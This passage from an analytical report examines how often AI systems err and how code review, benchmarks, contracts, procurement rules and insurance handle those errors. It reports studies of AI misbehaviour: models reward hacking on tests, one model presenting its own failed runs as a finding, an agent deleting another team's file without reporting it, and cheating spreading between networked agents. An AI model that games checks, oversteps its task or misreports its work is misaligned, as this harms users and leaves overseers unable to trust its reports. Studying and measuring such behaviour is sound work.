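If people were letting more errors through, more code should need repair later. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later changes replaced or removed agent-written and human-written lines at similar rates overall, but agent-written code had a 46% higher rate of corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reversals). Agent-written code also needed about 6% more maintenance for every additional ten percentage points of code that a project merged without review. Projects that reviewed less code may have been less careful in other ways too.

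The 46% figure depends on correctly identifying why someone changed a line. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) repeated the analysis on different data and found that the result for corrective maintenance changed with the classification method. Language models agreed with human judgments much better than keyword rules did. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their classifier agreed closely with one author's labels on a sample of 100 changes, so their result deserves some weight. Rahman and colleagues also found that code from agents working under supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to go unmodified for longer than human code. This could be because the code was good or because nobody looked at it again.

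Companies report the most dramatic figures. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) uses two years of records from 22,000 developers whose employers use Faros' analytics platform. Faros compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use to its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
| --- | --- |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31.3% |
| Review comments per pull request | +25% |
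| Average size of a pull request | +51.3% |
| Bugs per pull request | +28.7% |
| Incidents per pull request | +242.7% |
| Monthly incidents | +57.9% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16.2% |

Bugs per pull request rose 28.7%, while pull request size rose 51.3%, so there may have been about 15% fewer bugs per line changed (1.287 / 1.513 ≈ 0.85). Each pull request still added more bugs to the product and gave reviewers more to read.

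Faros's incident figures are hard to reconcile. It claims that the risk per change more than tripled, but if monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and merged pull requests by 16.2%, incidents per pull request should have risen by only about 36% (1.579 ÷ 1.162), unless teams shrank drastically. Faros may have calculated the figures from different groups of teams, but the claim needs a better explanation.

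The rise in unreviewed merges is the most relevant figure for falling standards, but the starting share is unknown, so the increase could be from 3% to 4% or from 30% to 39%. Review comments also increased, although AI wrote some of them. Overloaded teams may be skipping some reviews and spending longer on others without having decided to accept more bugs.

### What a log would have to show

Less checking is evidence of a lower standard only if errors are as common and damaging as before and checking takes as much effort. Otherwise, people may be checking less because it is less worthwhile, as in the earlier example with made-up figures.

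*Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the estimated market value of the average session's work rose by 27%. Neither figure directly measures how often errors occurred or how serious they were, so the figures don't show how much checking users should have done.

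None of these studies of everyday use holds both the error rate and the stakes constant. Yu and colleagues came fairly close by following the same reviewers and checking that pull requests hadn't become smaller, but size is a poor substitute for either. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands came closer, since every tester faced one clearly dangerous command and no real damage was possible. The fall from 17% to 5% in that experiment is good evidence that attention fades during a session, but it can't show that people had decided to accept more danger. The testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

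A software company could run a better test on its own reviewers, with their consent. It would plant known errors in otherwise sound changes to one part of a product, and remove any that reviewers missed before the changes were released. Six months later, it would repeat the test on the same part of the product, with errors of the same kind and frequency. It would also have to tell reviewers the error rate both times, because people who wrongly believe that the AI has improved may check less without tolerating more errors. With 100 planted errors in each period, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5% in the share of errors caught.

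## How AI failure rates are measured and engineered around

A company that plants errors in its own code knows how many there are to catch, but buyers and users depend on published measurements of how often AI products fail. These measurements vary widely with the product, the task and what the testers count as a failure. Engineers can build a system that fails less often than the AI model inside it, so the model's failure rate may not be the one that matters.

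### How often current products fail

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran one of the largest tests of chatbots' answers about the news. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The EBU and BBC reported that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* reports that 81% had a problem of some kind. According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, 20% had major accuracy errors, such as outdated information or details the chatbot made up.

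The same answers have a failure rate of 81%, 45% or 20%, depending on how bad an answer has to be to count as a failure. The rate also differed widely between products. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mainly because of poor sourcing. The other three assistants averaged about 35%, assuming each of the four supplied a quarter of the answers.

The EBU and BBC don't seem to have published a later round, and all four products have changed since. The business professor Ethan Mollick tried Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 before its launch in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) writes that the model is still well behind people at some tasks, but that its weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He is giving his impression as an experienced user and doesn't report an error rate.

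AI models still fail often on harder work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards staff apply to a colleague's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. But the success rate for finished work was zero, because Epoch would have rejected every output or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

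A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. But Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task from the original test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right in one try. A test that drops each task once models master it will keep recording failures, however much the models improve.

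The security company Gray Swan measures reward hacking, in which an agent finds a shortcut that satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rates vary so widely, even among one company's models, that a statement about how often "AI" cheats means very little.

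An average cheating rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios is also hard to interpret. It could describe an agent that cheats about once in 125 runs whatever the task, or one that cheats a fifth of the time in one scenario and never in the others. The second agent would be much worse for a company whose work resembled that scenario. Testers can also miss some of the cheating. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses an automated monitor to find cheating in its own tests and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

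In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) relays the worry that such a model would also misbehave when more is at stake. That is plausible, but a low-stakes test can't measure how much better or worse the model would behave on high-stakes tasks.

### One attempt or several

Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is

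1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The chance that all k succeed, written pass^k, is

pᵏ

If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds (pass@4) is 99.8%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 41%. A developer could advertise either figure for the same agent.

Pass@k suits a programmer who runs the agent four times and uses automatic tests to pick out a version that works. It's misleading when nobody can tell which of the four is right. If the agent can pass the tests without solving the problem, extra attempts also give it more chances to do that. Pass^k suits an airline whose agent handles refunds, because every refund must be right and most customers won't ask four times.

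Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are easier than others. The table compares two imaginary agents that both succeed 80% of the time.

| Agent | At least one of four succeeds | All four succeed | Consistency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | 99.8% | 41% | 0.36 |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest | 80% | 80% | 1 |

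The last column uses a formula from the Princeton University paper *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The formula scores each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averages the scores over all tasks. An agent that fails every time gets a perfect 1, so the score measures predictability rather than success. The second agent in the table is easier to work with because its users can learn which tasks not to give it.

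Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks, five times each. Accuracy rose a great deal over that period, but a combined score for consistency, robustness and the accuracy of the agents' stated confidence rose only slightly. Agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, even though the researchers had turned off random sampling where the model allowed it. Many still performed well when a tool broke but did worse when someone reworded the instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a problem.

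Recent models were better at estimating how likely they were to be right overall, and they broke the airline's rules less often. But on the general assistant tasks, their confidence was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Users need that distinction if they want to check only the doubtful answers.

The customer service test also shows how a bad answer key can inflate a failure rate. Other researchers found errors, such as wrong official answers, in 24 of its original 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly. Their conclusions are based on two kinds of task, with one software setup for each, and the newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are already some way behind the latest.

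They argue that an agent that completes 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. If a company moves the same agent from assisting staff to working alone, its customers could therefore face more errors even though the agent's measured failure rate stays the same.

### How long a task an agent can complete

The research organization METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can handle, based on how long each task takes a human expert. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and estimated that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

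METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers pay experts to do most of the tasks and record how long they take. They then run an agent six times on each task, fit a curve of its success rate against task length, and find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, these were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Raising GPT-5's success rate from 50% to 80% therefore meant giving it tasks less than a fifth as long.

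METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and small choices of method would change the answer. The curve itself gives a rough idea. It assumes that the logarithm of the odds of success falls by the same amount each time the task doubles in length. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50%, 4 to 1 at 80% and 99 to 1 at 99%. Getting from 1 to 4 meant dividing the length by about 5.5, so getting from 1 to 99 means dividing it by

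5.5^(ln 99 / ln 4) ≈ 280

which leaves a task of about 30 seconds. That number shouldn't be taken literally. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A horizon that falls in that range, as GPT-5's 80% horizon did, can move a long way on a small change in success rate.

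METR reports that its 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends and expects the same at higher success rates. Commenters in the forum discussion *METR Time Horizons* thought the two had recently started to diverge, though some suspected noise in the latest 50% estimates. If the divergence is real, the length of tasks that agents can complete half the time is growing faster than the length they can complete reliably.

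The newest models are too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, its horizon was about 11 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities METR tracks are getting harder to measure.

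METR uses a 50% success rate because it is the easiest point on the curve to estimate, and nobody there has suggested that failing half the time is acceptable. But the claim that "this model can do 12-hour tasks" is easy to repeat and omits the 50% failure rate.

### Weighting errors by their consequences

Air traffic controllers give pilots short, dense instructions in which one wrong number can put two aircraft on a collision course. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested how well eight language models could extract the important details from 500 real instructions. They asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India how serious an error in each kind of detail would be, and turned the ratings into weights. The aircraft's call sign, the runway and the altitude each got 1.0, and a radio frequency got 0.4.

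A weighted average alone would still let several correct minor details make up for a wrong altitude. Chang and colleagues therefore multiplied instead of adding. If a model gets details worth a share m of the total weight wrong, its score for that instruction is roughly

0.00001ᵐ

In one example, an output that confused Singapore Ground with Singapore Tower missed 8% of the weight and scored 0.39. An output that gave flight level 250 instead of 240 missed 32% and scored 0.02, whereas a weighted average would have given it 0.68.

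GPT-5.4 scored 0.737 out of 1 on a standard measure that treats all details alike, but 0.541 on the multiplied score. Most of that drop comes from the multiplication, which lets nothing compensate for a serious error. The weights mattered less, since GPT-5.4's weighted average was 0.774, slightly above its standard score. Such strictness would be too harsh for a holiday itinerary but seems right for air traffic control, where the multiplied score also matched controllers' own ratings of the outputs better than the standard measure did (r = 0.68 against 0.44).

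Some of the failures were also milder than they sound, since models often kept a heading's number but put it in the wrong field. The researchers raised the average score of four models from 0.319 to 0.598 by adding aviation rules and worked examples to the prompt. They still consider all the models far from reliable enough for real control rooms.

In another test, models judged the danger of mistakes pilots made when repeating instructions back. GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus scored almost the same on extracting details (0.338 and 0.343), so someone choosing between them on accuracy would have seen little difference. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 45.9% of cases, and Qwen-Plus in 4.9%.

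*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes most failures of AI agents as benign and a few as catastrophic. Public complaints fit this pattern. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. Nobody verified the reports, and people probably post about their worst experiences, so the true share of severe failures may well be lower.

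Even with that mix, a user who meets 20 failures has about an even chance of seeing no severe ones (0.966²⁰ ≈ 50%). Twenty mild failures in a row could then give the same false assurance as the shuttle's 24 safe flights.

### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

These failure rates are arguably no cause for alarm, because engineers can build reliable systems from unreliable parts. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to do this for computing machines by duplicating components and taking a majority vote among the copies. Engineers have relied on redundancy ever since. The internet constantly loses packets of data, but users rarely notice because computers send them again.

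Suppose three AI checkers each judge whether a contract contains a certain clause, and each is wrong 5% of the time, independently. The majority is wrong only if at least two of them are, which has a probability of

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Using five checkers lowers the failure rate to about 0.1%. As AI models get cheaper, adding four more checkers may cost less than making one model much better. The errors that matter to customers are the ones left in the finished work, as they are for a user who corrects a tool's wrong answers.

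I think this argument would be conclusive if models failed independently. Voting also requires answers that can be compared, so it works better for "is this clause present?" than for "summarize this contract". But engineers can often break a large job into questions like the first.

### When errors coincide

Models' errors tend to coincide, because some questions are hard for all of them. Suppose a fifth of the contracts are badly drafted, and each of three checkers is wrong about a quarter of those and never wrong about the rest. Each still errs 5% of the time overall. But the majority is wrong about 15.6% of the badly drafted contracts, or 3.1% of all contracts, which is more than four times the 0.7% expected if their errors were independent. If each checker were wrong about most of the badly drafted contracts, the majority would be wrong more often than a single checker.

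Running the same model repeatedly on a task helps least. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so more attempts could help only with that last group.

Using models from different companies should help more, but they also share some weaknesses. Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation for every model they tested. Chang and colleagues found that models were generally weak on conditions such as "after passing RIVER", which determine when a pilot may act. Neither team reports how often two models made the same mistake on the same item, which an engineer would need to know to calculate how much a vote would reduce errors.

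Agents that can see each other's work may also copy each other's misconduct. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Having an AI reviewer reject the cheat offered little protection, since 34% of agents still cheated afterwards. This failure spreads from agent to agent rather than coming from a blind spot they share, and engineers can limit it by preventing checkers from seeing each other's work.

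A language model is better paired with a check that fails for unrelated reasons, such as a calculator, a database that rejects impossible dates or a program that blocks refunds above a set amount. A person can also be that check, but only if they stay attentive. Anthropic's paid testers let through more than 86% of the planted dangerous commands, so they would have added very little to the system's safety.

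### Errors over many steps

Long tasks make small failure rates matter more. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one mistake ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

To complete a 100-step task 90% of the time, an AI agent can fail on only about one step in a thousand. An agent that fails on one step in a hundred would reach that rate if a check after each step caught and repaired 90% of its errors. If the check shares the agent's blind spots and catches only half, the agent would complete the task about 61% of the time.

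METR's results suggest that this model underestimates success on long tasks. If GPT-5 had made fatal errors at a constant rate, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply a 6% success rate on tasks four times as long. The curve through GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons gives about 24%. Tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, so an agent with the right skills for a long task may complete it easily. Agents can also notice a mistake and go back, as many did in the Princeton tests when a tool failed.

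An agent can go back and fix a mistake only if the mistake is reversible. Faisal describes a Gray Swan test in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

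## What contracts, procurement rules and insurance say about AI errors

When an AI agent deletes a file that its user needed, the contract with the supplier largely determines who bears the loss. Contracts are useful evidence of how many errors buyers accept, because a buyer who insists on accuracy may have to pay more or lose the deal, whereas someone answering a survey can demand perfection without risking either. If buyers require AI to stay below a maximum failure rate, that number should also appear in their contracts.

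### What the standard terms promise

Barry reports in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print* that every major provider of AI to businesses refuses to guarantee accurate output. They also exclude liability for knock-on losses and typically cap damages at the last 12 months' fees. OpenAI supplies its services "as is". Microsoft does not guarantee that Copilot's output is accurate or suitable for making decisions, and it holds users responsible for how they use it.

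Consumers get similar terms. Loyal Agents, a project that wants AI companies to accept duties of loyalty to their users, reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four left the risk of relying on a wrong answer with the user, and paying for a subscription made little difference. Google limited its liability for Gemini to the greater of $200 and a year's fees, so someone who paid $20 a month could recover at most $240.

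A liability cap limits what a supplier pays for breaking a promise. If the supplier never promised accurate answers, a customer who loses money because of a wrong answer may have no claim at all, although courts don't enforce every disclaimer.

These terms are poor evidence that standards have fallen, because ordinary software came with similar ones. Google applies its general terms of service, which date from May 2024, to Gemini. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract software company Agiloft, told Barry that AI companies disclaim their output more explicitly but otherwise use the contract that businesses have accepted from software vendors for decades.

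Mark Khater, who heads a strategy centre at the University of Cambridge, objects that the old contract assumed a person controlled what the software did. That assumption fails when an agent makes a payment without anyone approving it. If he is right, AI companies have kept the old wording, but it now makes customers responsible for decisions that nobody on their side made.

### What AI contracts leave out

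*Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack's analysis for Stanford Law School's CodeX programme, compares a sample of AI contracts with ordinary software subscription contracts. The data came from TermScout, a company that rates the fairness of technology contracts.

| Term | AI contracts | Software subscriptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier promises that the product will work as documented | 17% | 42% |
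| Supplier promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Supplier limits its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Contract limits the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |

Two different promises have the same figure, 17%, and are easy to confuse. Eighty-eight percent of AI suppliers limit what they might have to pay, only seven points above the figure for software subscriptions. But Mack says that AI suppliers often set the limit below the industry norm.

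Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts were in the sample. If TermScout chose them at random and the software figures are close to exact, about 20 AI contracts would make chance an unlikely explanation for the 25-point gap in documentation warranties, and about 120 would do the same for the seven-point gap in liability caps. Another possible explanation is that many AI suppliers are young companies, which might have offered weak warranties whatever they sold. The figures are also fairly old, since the website State of AI dates them to March 2025.

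Even the 42% of software suppliers who give a documentation warranty may not be promising much about errors. If the supplier states in a chatbot's manual that it sometimes makes mistakes, a chatbot that does so is working as documented. The customer could complain if an advertised feature didn't exist, but not about false answers unless the manual gave an accuracy figure. AI suppliers give warranties less often, but that doesn't mean they used to guarantee a failure rate and have stopped.

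A supplier can make a promise about its error rate without predicting individual errors. A cloud company can't predict its next outage, but it can promise 99.9% availability and refund part of the fee when it falls short. Suppliers' argument that AI is too unpredictable for firm warranties is therefore a weak excuse on its own.

Suppliers of general-purpose chatbots have a better argument for not promising accuracy, because they don't know what customers will ask. One customer wants a birthday poem and another wants tax advice, so there is no agreed set of questions for measuring accuracy. If this is the real obstacle, accuracy promises should appear first in contracts for AI that does one specific job.

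### Silence and hard bargaining

Most negotiated contracts don't seem to address AI specifically yet. For Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026), analysts searched more than 670 publicly filed agreements for technology services and development, all signed since the start of 2023, and rarely found terms specific to AI.

If a contract for custom software doesn't mention AI, the supplier's ordinary warranties normally cover whatever it delivers, including code that an AI wrote. The old standard stays in force because nobody has negotiated an exception, so the silence doesn't mean that the parties are indifferent to errors. The search may also have missed some AI terms, because suppliers increasingly put them in addenda and policies outside the main agreement, according to LawSnap's *Five AI Contract Questions to Ask Before Your Next Renewal*.

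Lawyers who negotiate large deals say buyers are becoming more demanding. Shelkey, who leads the technology contracts practice at the law firm Morgan Lewis, writes in *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) that two years earlier many agreements covered AI with a generic disclaimer or not at all. According to Shelkey, buyers who depend on AI for core business processes now increasingly reject contracts without warranties, and more deals include performance benchmarks, accuracy thresholds and a duty to put things right when the output falls short.

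He gives no counts, and a law firm that sells help with such negotiations has a reason to present them as important. But his account is compatible with Bloomberg Law's search. A few demanding deals in 2026 would barely affect a total counted from the start of 2023, and most of the 670 agreements may have had little to do with AI.

In an example from Morgan Lewis' *AI Deliverables and Liability*, a supplier uses an AI coding tool to build a software module, and the tool introduces a security flaw. The customer will typically argue that this is no different from a human programmer's mistake, so the usual warranty applies. A buyer who takes that position still holds the finished work to the same standard, regardless of who or what produced it.

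Suppliers have a stronger case against bearing the loss when the customer contributed to the error. If a bank supplies faulty data for an AI-generated financial model, or skips a human review it agreed to do, it is reasonable for the bank to bear the loss. Morgan Lewis therefore suggests making the supplier responsible for producing what the contract describes, and the customer responsible for its own data, changes and decisions.

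Many buyers with the power to bargain don't use it. Khater recommends that businesses ask for an accuracy warranty suited to the particular use, partial compensation for serious inaccuracies and disclosure of known problems. According to Barry, large financial institutions could demand all of these, but most don't. Kevin Williams, who runs an AI consultancy, said companies give Copilot or ChatGPT to hundreds of employees with about as much scrutiny as a newsletter subscription would get.

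### How an accuracy clause works

A buyer who wants an accuracy clause needs to agree with the supplier on the test set, the metric, the threshold and the remedy. If a city council buys an AI tool to read invoices, for example, the supplier might agree to a threshold of no more than 2% of invoices read wrongly.

The test set should be a sample of the council's own invoices, with the correct answers worked out in advance. The supplier shouldn't see it, because it could tune the tool to pass on those invoices without making it accurate on others. The metric defines what counts as an error. A misspelt street name may not matter, but a misplaced decimal point in the total does. The choice of metric can matter more than the threshold, as it did in the broadcasters' test of chatbots.

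Setting the threshold is complicated because a sample gives only an estimate of the true error rate. The council could test 150 invoices and allow up to three errors, which is 2%. Or it could allow no errors, which by the rule of three would give it 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 2%. It could also pay for a much bigger test. The table shows the chance that tools of different quality would pass each test, if errors are independent.

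| True error rate | Up to 3 errors in 150 | No errors in 150 | Up to 30 errors in 1,500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 94% | 22% | Over 99% |
| 2% | 65% | 5% | About 55% |
| 4% | 15% | 0.2% | Under 0.1% |

If the council allows three errors in a test of 150 invoices, a tool with twice the permitted error rate still has a 15% chance of passing. If it allows none, a tool with half the permitted rate has an almost 80% chance of failing. A test of 1,500 invoices separates good tools from bad ones far better, but someone has to prepare the correct answers. Two contracts that both specify 2% can therefore differ greatly in strictness, and a buyer could relax the standard without changing that figure by agreeing to a smaller test.

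A supplier's incentive to meet an accuracy threshold depends on the remedy for missing it. Local Government Lawyer, a publication for lawyers who advise British councils, describes accuracy thresholds as a service level, like availability, that the parties can back with service credits. These are discounts the customer gets when the service falls short. Suppose a council pays $10,000 a month for an AI tool, uses it to process 10,000 invoices a month and spends $50 correcting each error. If the error rate rises from 2% to 4%, the council has 200 more errors to correct each month, at a cost of $10,000. A 10% service credit would return only $1,000 of that. The supplier might well find it cheaper to pay the credit every month than to improve the tool.

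Morgan Lewis suggests correcting or redoing the work as the first remedy for ordinary defects. That suits a software module or a report, which the customer can send back, but it helps little if an agent has already paid the wrong supplier.

The clause also has to cover updates. A test result applies to one version of a model, and AI companies replace their models often, so the council would need a new test after each update or the right to keep the old version.

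Some buyers ask for much more than a threshold. *Pro-Buyer AI Addendum*, by Lutz, Rubin and colleagues, offers a contract template prepared with an American Bar Association task force. In it, the supplier promises that its AI system will not cause any harm, including economic loss, and accepts liability even for "unpredictable behavior" of its algorithms. Taken literally, this requires zero harmful failures, which is stricter than the limit for flight controls. No supplier could be sure of keeping such a promise, so it is probably more useful as an opening negotiating position than as a measure of what buyers expect to get. The template has a place for the buyer's own requirements, but no accuracy figure.

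### What governments require when they buy AI

Governments buy on a large scale and publish their rules, so they could set a maximum error rate for other buyers to copy. The main American and European documents call for testing, but none sets a general maximum error rate.

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum to federal agencies on buying AI. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to test AI systems before buying them, as far as practicable, and to have contracts that let them monitor performance regularly afterwards. When agencies run independent evaluations, they must use data of their own choosing, which the supplier should not be able to see. The memorandum encourages but does not require agencies to make suppliers meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or return to the old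 one if the new one falls short.

The memorandum also exempts common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text. So every day an official could be using AI that nobody had tested under these rules.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for federal agencies, produced three versions of an AI clause in 2026. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed certain principles, including that a system "must be truthful" when users asked for facts. After objections from industry, GSA published a second draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the second draft added a requirement that GSA give a contractor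 written notice and a chance to fix the problem before making it pay for removing a system that broke those principles.

The final clause took effect on 19 October. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure a language model so that it prioritizes accuracy and acknowledges uncertainty (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the costs of removing the system can't exceed 25% of the order's value, which is $250,000 on a $1 million order.

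None of the three versions specifies an error rate, so a contractor that makes the required effort has complied even if its chatbot is often wrong. The standard for airborne software also requires a process instead of a rate, but it describes the required work in far more detail than "reasonable efforts" does.

GSA softened the promise it asks of contractors but strengthened the government's right to suspend their AI. Earlier drafts let the government suspend a system until the contractor had dealt with performance problems, while the final clause lets it suspend a model at any time. The government can also run its own automated tests for truthfulness, and contractors have seven days to report a change that materially worsens accuracy. The clause overrides any conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, so a contractor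 can't cancel these rights with its usual click-through agreement. The number of errors the government tolerates therefore depends on how officials act on their test results.

GSA seems to have loosened the rule because suppliers bargained over it, so the softer wording is weak evidence that officials had got used to AI errors. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the June draft. Their complaints included the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles", which covered political neutrality as well as truthfulness.

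The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), a voluntary template for public bodies, come closest to requiring a numerical level of accuracy. The supplier must achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" and test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the parties defined in advance. The buyer can audit the system every year and set a deadline for fixing any defects, and a supplier that misses the deadline is in default. But the annex on accuracy contains only an instruction to the buyer: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." The supplier also judges whether the system's remaining risk is acceptable.

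Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, calls the article on accuracy "an empty shell". He expects public bodies without much expertise to negotiate the missing details with suppliers or ask bidders to propose them, which would let the sellers set the standard. The Commission has a reason for leaving the details out, since one accuracy figure couldn't suit both a parking chatbot and a system that assesses benefit claims. To allow for such differences, Sanchez-Graells wants a library of developed options for the annexes, so that inexperienced buyers wouldn't have to start from scratch.

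British guidance also leaves the figure to the buyer. The UK government's *Guidelines for AI procurement*, published in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, recommend describing the results a buyer needs instead of a particular technology, and choosing suppliers with sound testing and performance practices, according to Local Government Lawyer. *AI Buyers Guidance*, from the government's purchasing agency, Crown Commercial Service, tells buyers to consider "any acceptable liabilities and appetite for risk". *Procuring trust*, by the law firm Gowling WLG, is more practical, advising buyers to define how to test accuracy in their own use and to agree on what the supplier will measure and report.

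| Document | Duty concerning accuracy | Who sets the error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US budget office memorandum | Agencies test before buying and monitor afterwards | Nobody, unless the agency chooses to |
| GSA clause | Contractor makes "reasonable efforts" | Nobody, but the government can test and suspend |
| EU model clauses | Supplier tests against agreed thresholds | The buyer, in a blank annex |
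| UK guidance | Buyer describes results and asks for evidence of testing | The buyer |

The regular monitoring in these rules shows that governments are planning for AI that fails some of the time, since monitoring would make little sense for a product that either worked or didn't. Most of the rules are new, so they can't show that governments have abandoned an older accuracy requirement for AI.

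### What insurers will cover

Insurers must either price the risk of AI errors or exclude it, and some have chosen to exclude it. State of AI's *AI in Client-Facing Contracts* reports that Hamilton Insurance Group has an exclusion in professional liability policies for any claim "in any way involving" generative AI. W.R. Berkley has a similarly broad exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professional firms. By January 2026, several insurers were also asking customers renewing their policies for assurances about how they governed their use of AI.

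These exclusions are evidence that some insurers don't regard AI errors as a normal cost of doing business. Insurers might exclude these errors even if they don't think AI fails too often, because a new technology's short claims history makes losses hard to price. They also rely on their customers' losses being mostly independent, and a faulty update to a popular model could harm thousands of customers in the same week.

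A business can bear most of the loss from an AI error if its insurance excludes AI and its supplier's liability is capped. Suppose an accountancy firm pays $50,000 a year for an AI tool, and one of the tool's errors costs a client $2 million. If the firm is liable to the client and the supplier's liability is capped at a year's fees, the firm can recover at most $50,000 from the supplier, and perhaps nothing if the supplier never promised accuracy. If the firm's professional insurance excludes AI, it must pay at least $1.95 million itself. The template by Lutz and colleagues is meant to prevent this by requiring the supplier to carry cyber insurance of at least $5 million per incident, but a cyber policy may not cover a wrong answer if there was no security breach.

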